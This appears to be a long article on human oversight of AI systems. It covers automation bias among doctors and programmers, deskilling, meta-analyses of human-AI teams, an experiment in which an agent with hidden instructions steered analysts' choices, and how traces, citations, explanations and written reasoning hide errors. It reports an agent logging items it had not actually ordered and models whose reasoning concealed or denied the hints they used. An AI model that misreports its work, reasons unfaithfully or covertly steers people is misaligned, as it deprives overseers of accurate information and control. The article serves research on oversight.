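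Participants who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. But people spent longer on a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes than on the refund defect, and only one in 12 fixed it, compared with nine of the 12 who got the refund defect.

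Participants fixed silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. One participant, who had been sure of all three solutions and had failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement suggests that feedback may help, but the second-round figure describes people who had good reason to expect hidden errors, and programmers seldom get such feedback on their ordinary work.

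Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had handled one correct function in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one or two more successes would have changed it considerably. The researchers treat the result as suggestive, which seems right. It is what one would expect if a single success restored users' trust and made them complacent.

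These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant gave this as a reason for not trying harder. But the agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks. Errors are much rarer in most real work, which makes them harder to catch.

### What happens to skills that nobody uses

In this experiment, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The researchers detected no effect from experience with AI agents. If overseers are useful because they know the underlying work, it matters whether they keep that knowledge after AI takes over the work.

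Bainbridge argued that operators of automated plants lose the skills they need to step in. Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Diagnosing faults also takes practice, because people easily recall only the knowledge they use often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. Yet the operator of an automated plant takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

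It is also ironic to ask a person to verify a computer's decisions when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong, since people can sometimes recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one, as with the $50 that should have been zero. But AI is moving the overseer's job closer to what Bainbridge described.

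The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

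The drop is large, but the study can't show that AI caused it because there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Something else that changed that winter may have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective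 trial that found no change in skill.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark adenomas. Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). Such a habit would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

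If the AI stays switched on, its benefit to patients may well outweigh any loss of skill among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But a doctor who is there to find what the AI misses must do so unaided, and that ability may have declined.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that overseers need. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This is a good distinction, but their evidence that agent users' abilities decline comes largely from self-reports and early studies of people writing essays with AI. *Looks Fine to Me* partly supports both sides.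 It found that people improved a great deal once they learned what they had missed, but that those who regularly handed work to agents were no better at catching defects than those who didn't. People apparently need feedback as well as practice to adapt, and they get no feedback from a silent defect until it does damage.

### Trusting the machine too little

People also reject good advice, so making overseers more suspicious may not help. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better by copying its answers. They left a lot of correct advice unused, although some of the gap may reflect badly phrased questions instead of distrust, and this was one trial on written cases.

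This problem is also older than AI. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

People who distrust an AI too much can replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor working alone is right in 75. If the doctor overrides 20 of the AI's answers without being able to tell good ones from bad, about 18 of the 20 will have been correct. The doctor will get about 15 of them right, so the total falls from 90 to 87. If the doctor could identify and override only the ten wrong answers, and was still right 75% of the time, the total would rise to 97 or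 98.

The same person can therefore trust a machine both too much and too little, accepting its wrong answers and rejecting its right ones. A general warning to be more careful doesn't help them tell which is which. It leads them to stop more errors but also to raise more false alarms, rejecting correct work or blocking safe actions. Uber's engineers faced this trade-off when they delayed the emergency brake. The people who supervised Operator faced it too. Stopping the agent whenever it surprised them would protect them from a manipulative website, but it would also interrupt a lot of harmless work on an honest one.

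## Do experts keep their own judgement when an AI advises them?

Experts should be better than other people at telling an AI's good advice from bad, because they know the work. When a question has a right answer, such as whether a scan shows cancer, researchers can test this by comparing how often experts are right with and without the advice. But experts also make judgement calls that have several defensible answers, such as which statistical method suits a set of data. Researchers can't count errors in these cases, so they can only measure how much the advice changes experts' answers.

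### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that compared how people, an AI, and people working with the AI did on the same tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments therefore did not show complementarity on average, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

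The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of the better performer by 0.23. The shortfall depended heavily on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
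|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The last two rows are the most important for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People with the AI would have done better to accept every answer it gave. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

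In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, while people who are worse than the AI override it in the wrong cases. If so, giving a human reviewer the final decision will reduce average accuracy more as AI systems become better than people at more tasks.

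An overseer can be useful even while lowering average accuracy, however. Someone who overturns five correct answers but prevents one disaster may still be worth employing. An organisation may also have to keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons. The useful comparison is then between people with AI and people without it, and people with AI do clearly better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and found almost the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone.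 Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. But the two analyses agree despite covering almost entirely different studies, so the shortfall is unlikely to be limited to older systems.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 finding is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, but it suggests that having a person judge the AI's complete answer is a poor way to combine human and AI work.

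### Doctors given wrong advice

These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Some researchers deliberately give experts wrong AI advice to see how they handle it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded the diagnostic reasoning.

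The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. Only half the flawed-advice group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group did so. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

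Longer experience helps somewhat. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
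|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. An employer who judged them only on ordinary days, when the AI was right, would not have known which of them could cope with its mistakes. Even the very experienced radiologists correctly assessed fewer than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

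Doctors can be more accurate overall with an AI that sometimes misleads them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. Doctors who were wrong changed their answer 64% of the time when the model was right, and doctors who were right kept theirs 65% of the time when the model was wrong.

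When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted 77% of the correct advice they needed, up from 34%, but resisted only 35% of the wrong advice, down from 92%. The citations made doctors more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice, and did not help them tell the two apart. Advice with citations may have differed in other ways too, but doctors who treat a reference as a sign of reliability would produce this pattern.

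*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that doctors struggled to learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. The AI sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not, although all of them responded equally. The doctors treated a series of these patients and saw the outcomes, which were enough to reveal the error. They had to work out for themselves that the labels were wrong, whereas the researchers in *Looks Fine to Me* told programmers which solutions had failed.

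However, experts can be wrong to reject an AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors rejected the AI's recommendation more often than junior doctors did, but were right in just 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. Across all 1,300 assessments, doctors corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's recommendation and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

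Radiologists in another experiment did no better on average with help from an AI that outperformed two-thirds of them, according to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). They often overrode its confident predictions.

### What the Swedish mammography trial did differently

The best evidence that experts and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The other cancers, known as interval cancers, were diagnosed between screenings.

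*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews trials of AI in breast screening and reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. False positives did not increase significantly, and radiologists had 44% less reading work. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

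These figures imply that about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and about 1.8 in the standard group. The higher detection rate therefore came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, and only slightly from fewer appearing later. This raises the possibility of overdiagnosis, or finding cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

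The radiologists in this trial examined every mammogram themselves rather than approving an AI's answer. The AI was mainly used to decide how many radiologists would read each one. It gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 while two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. If the AI scored a healthy woman too high, her mammogram got an extra reading. If it scored a cancer too low, one radiologist still had a chance to find it. By contrast, when a programmer wrongly approves an agent's command, the command runs.

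One weakness of the Swedish rule is that cancers scoring below 10 get one reader instead of two. When researchers applied the version of the software used in the trial to past screenings, 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found scored 10, so about 13% would have had only one reader. But the software also gave a score of 10 to 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed.

The Swedish radiologists also saw the AI's output while they read, so a wrong mark could still have swayed them. A different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, removed that risk by keeping the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a procedure in which two radiologists read each mammogram and the AI read it separately. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This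 combination did better than two radiologists alone.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. It therefore shows that AI support improved on human screening, but not that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI may have helped, but the confidence intervals overlap (1.00 to 1.09 and 0.93 to 1.04), and these ratios don't account for false alarms.

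### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In all these studies, errors eventually become apparent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) instead examines decisions with no single right answer. It tests the common assumption that an agent can write the code and run the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter, such as what to measure.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each used Claude Code to help analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3% to 4% to justify the service.

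The analysis involved four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
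| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know the agent had an assigned preference, and none guessed.

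On the four analytical choices, analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This would happen if they followed the agent on 72% of the choices and ignored it on the other 28%, because they would still match it on half of those by luck. The 72% matches Herdagdelen and colleagues' estimate that the agent's lean shifted the choice by 72 percentage points.

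The lean's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 people, that result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to one about twice as large. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. In an analysis outside the main plan, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

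*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants, a third of the total, had already started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data, so the delay would be a serious problem for a borderline result. It matters little for a 72-point effect, and the researchers reported the recommendation result as non-significant under their registered plan.

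Analysts seldom formed their own view before hearing the agent's, though doing so would have made it easier to resist. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, which made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when the agent agreed with them. KIberblick's recommendation to write down one's own view before asking the agent is therefore sensible but far from a complete defence.

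Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other participants.

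Several features of the trial probably made deference more likely. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other side. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. But experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal.

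Expertise mattered more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals used an agent to work on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though they finished less as a result. This is compatible with the result of the coin-flip trial, because experts know how to look for mistakes and the agent's suggestions in that trial contained none.

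### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible suggestion?

Psychologists normally define overreliance as accepting wrong advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that this definition requires a right answer, which their four analytical choices did not have. An analyst who chose yield per hectare because the agent favoured it ended up with a reasonable measure and could give a good reason for it. Some participants may have been persuaded, which is normal when talking to a well-informed colleague, while others may have just gone along with the agent, and the trial can't distinguish between the two.

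There is also a strong practical case for using the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative should probably choose the reports written with AI, even if an agent made most of the judgement calls.

This becomes a problem when someone treats the analyst's signature as evidence of independent judgement. An organisation might ask a second analyst to repeat the work and take agreement between the two as reassurance. Suppose that analysts working without AI would split evenly on each of the four choices. Two of them would then agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both used agents that favour the same options, and each analyst followed the agent 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about 33% of the time. Their agreement would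 partly reflect the agents' influence, and readers of the two reports could not tell how much.

Agents in ordinary use seem to share leanings. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion without testing it against the alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly worried about research on AI safety, where analysts may rely on an AI's judgement in work meant to check AI systems. A developer, or anyone else who can write an agent's hidden instructions, could also steer its recommendations without the agent lying.

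An ordinary reviewer who looks for errors will miss the AI's influence and pass the report, because each choice is defensible and the code is correct. Asking the analyst how much they relied on AI won't help much either, since few participants mentioned the agent. Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusions. A reviewer can ask for the same explanation. For example, if the advisory service meets the board's threshold on yield per hectare but not on yield per unit of cost, the board needs to know that before it votes, regardless of whether the analyst or the AI chose the measure.

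## What must an overseer see to find a fault?

An overseer can find a fault only if it changes something they see. Grigorev caught the hundred unwanted resources because Terraform's list was far longer than he expected. But the destroy command would have looked the same whether the state file was right or wrong. Diagnostic tools use different information, so each reveals some errors but not others.

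| Tool | Made from | What the person sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The agent's record of its work | A long list of steps | A wrong step | Steps the agent misreported, small slips |
| Screenshots | Images of the browser | The pages the agent visited | A mismatch between report and page | Anything the agent never opened |
| Summary | The trace | A few sentences or a diagram | A bad plan | A good plan carried out badly |
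| Requirements and assumptions | The request and the trace | A checklist and a list of choices | An unmet condition, an unstated choice | A condition wrongly ticked or never listed |
| Citation | The source or calculation behind a claim | A link, passage or series of steps | A claim its source contradicts | Whatever the answer leaves out |
| Test | Finished code and chosen inputs | Pass or fail | Failure on those inputs | Failure on any others |
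| File comparison | Files before and after | The lines that changed | An unexpected change | A necessary change that nobody made |
| Certainty score | The model's probabilities | A percentage | Shaky answers | Confident errors |
| Explanation | The model's answer and inputs | Reasons in prose | Faulty logic | An error with a plausible justification |
| Internal reading | Numbers inside the model | Short descriptions | Information the model uses but doesn't state | Its own inventions |

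### Long traces hide small errors

A trace is a record of an agent's plan, reasoning, actions and results, shown to a person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

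In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could read the agent's plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions, and watch the browser live or look through stored screenshots. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

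The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the cart held only two items, but the participant believed the log, which listed three. The agent had written the log itself, so exposing the error would take other evidence, such as a screenshot. Participants also found the text repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else, and most of them expected to switch between an agent and other tasks.

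A trace also shows the agent's assumptions poorly. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct, using three designs that the researchers had made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short written account with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements an answer had to meet (for example, that a train ticket was for a Friday) and the assumptions the agent had made (for example, that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests). Participants could always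 see the full trace.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the specification tasks may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer on them and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some participants found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. That confusion may have helped if it led them to check the evidence.

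The flowchart may have done poorly because it can show that an agent visited the right page, but not whether the agent misread it. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did".

### Faster, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the trace. Selecting a requirement displayed the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

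| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The −0.65 means the time saved was about two-thirds of the usual spread in times. If results follow a bell curve, the average time with the new interface would be faster than about 74% of times with the old one, where 50% would mean no difference. The average accuracy would be higher than about 57% of the old interface's results. When people missed an error, their average confidence with the new interface would be higher than about 80% of the ratings with the old one. Only the confidence result has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. With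 so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and a useful gain in accuracy is still possible.

However, the published averages show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. They faced 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the averages are possible only if they caught 13 both times.

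People's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers needed another look. With the ordinary interface, average confidence was 5.0 for answers people rightly accepted and 3.6 for those they wrongly accepted. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. There were only 11 missed errors per interface, but the tick marks could explain the change. They were based on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could give an unmet requirement a green tick.

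The result might differ in ordinary use. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Software would also have to produce the checklists that the researchers made by hand, and would sometimes get them wrong.

### Sources that people can open

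A citation lets the overseer compare a claim with something the AI didn't write, but only if they open it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study is small, but Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on sources.

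A source can affect readers even if they don't open it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. The doctors who accepted more wrong advice when it came with a citation may have reacted the same way.

People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents next to each verdict from an AI fact-checker, and participants could open each document with one click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The participants were paid to assess the verdicts, so convenience may not explain all the difference.

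A reader given a link to a whole document still has to find the relevant part. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more exact kind of citation in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's South African mobile users abandoned their carts. Hovering over the number shows that the system selected mobile sessions from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. A reader who can't program can check these steps in seconds.

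In one experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of which were wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One wrong statement gave the share of website traffic from email among people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had left out the age filter.

| What people saw | Average rating of wrong statements | Average rating of correct statements |
|---|---|---|
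| The statement alone | +1.63 | +1.11 |
| The program code | +0.03 | +2.40 |
| The linked steps | −2.17 | +2.79 |

The system had already highlighted the wrong claims and the inconsistencies behind them in red, which makes the linked steps less impressive than they look. The experiment shows that people believe a correct warning when they can see the reason for it, but not that they would have found the missing filter themselves.

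### Why explanations can raise trust without exposing errors

Warren and colleagues also varied what the fact-checker wrote about its verdicts. One group saw only a verdict and a certainty score, a second also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read what had made the system more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The three groups used wrong verdicts 36%, 39% and 32% of the time, differences small enough to be due to chance. But 83% of those without a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups that had one.

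People therefore relied partly on the explanations instead of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the system was wrong about half the claims and people had good reason to be wary. With a more reliable system, people might stop opening the evidence and rely on the AI's account of it.

The same model usually writes both the answer and the explanation, and it can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong answer as for a right one. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives convincing reasons for 90% of both its right and wrong answers. An answer with convincing reasons is still only 80% likely to be right, although readers feel more certain of it. If the AI could give convincing reasons for only 45% of its wrong answers, but still for 90% of its right ones, an answer with convincing reasons would be 89% likely to be right. Explanations help readers detect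 errors only to the extent that readers find them less convincing when the answer is wrong.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't let people verify the answer. Some people also don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) initially assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed this was wrong.

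Explanations do help on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people who saw explanations agreed most often with the AI's correct answers and recovered best from its wrong ones. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. On a set of visual puzzles in the same study, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation made them more confident and no more accurate.

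A certainty score has a similar weakness. In the fact-checking study, the score was no guide to correctness because the researchers had balanced high and low scores across right and wrong verdicts. Participants still used the verdict 63% of the time when the score was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. Scores are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% certain are right about 80% of the time. Even then, about five of every 100 answers marked 95% certain will be wrong, and the score doesn't identify which ones.

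### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

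*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models disclosed the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found that the share of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so an overseer can't assume that one model's reasoning is as informative as another's.

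Training helps explain the gap. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, it gets no extra reward for writing down what actually led to them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a study in which this kind of training made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy.

Even when the reasoning hides nothing, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped models after each step of a solution, let them finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often they reached their original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

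importance = P(original answer, given the reasoning up to and including the step) − P(original answer, given only the reasoning before it)

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important. AI judges that read the solutions did better than a simple baseline at picking out the important steps, but far worse than they could have. Du and colleagues used small models and didn't test human readers, who might do better or worse.

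Written reasoning is still worth reading. If an agent writes that it is estimating a price it couldn't find, the overseer has a good reason to investigate. Du and colleagues also cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. But reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes.

### Reading a model's internal states

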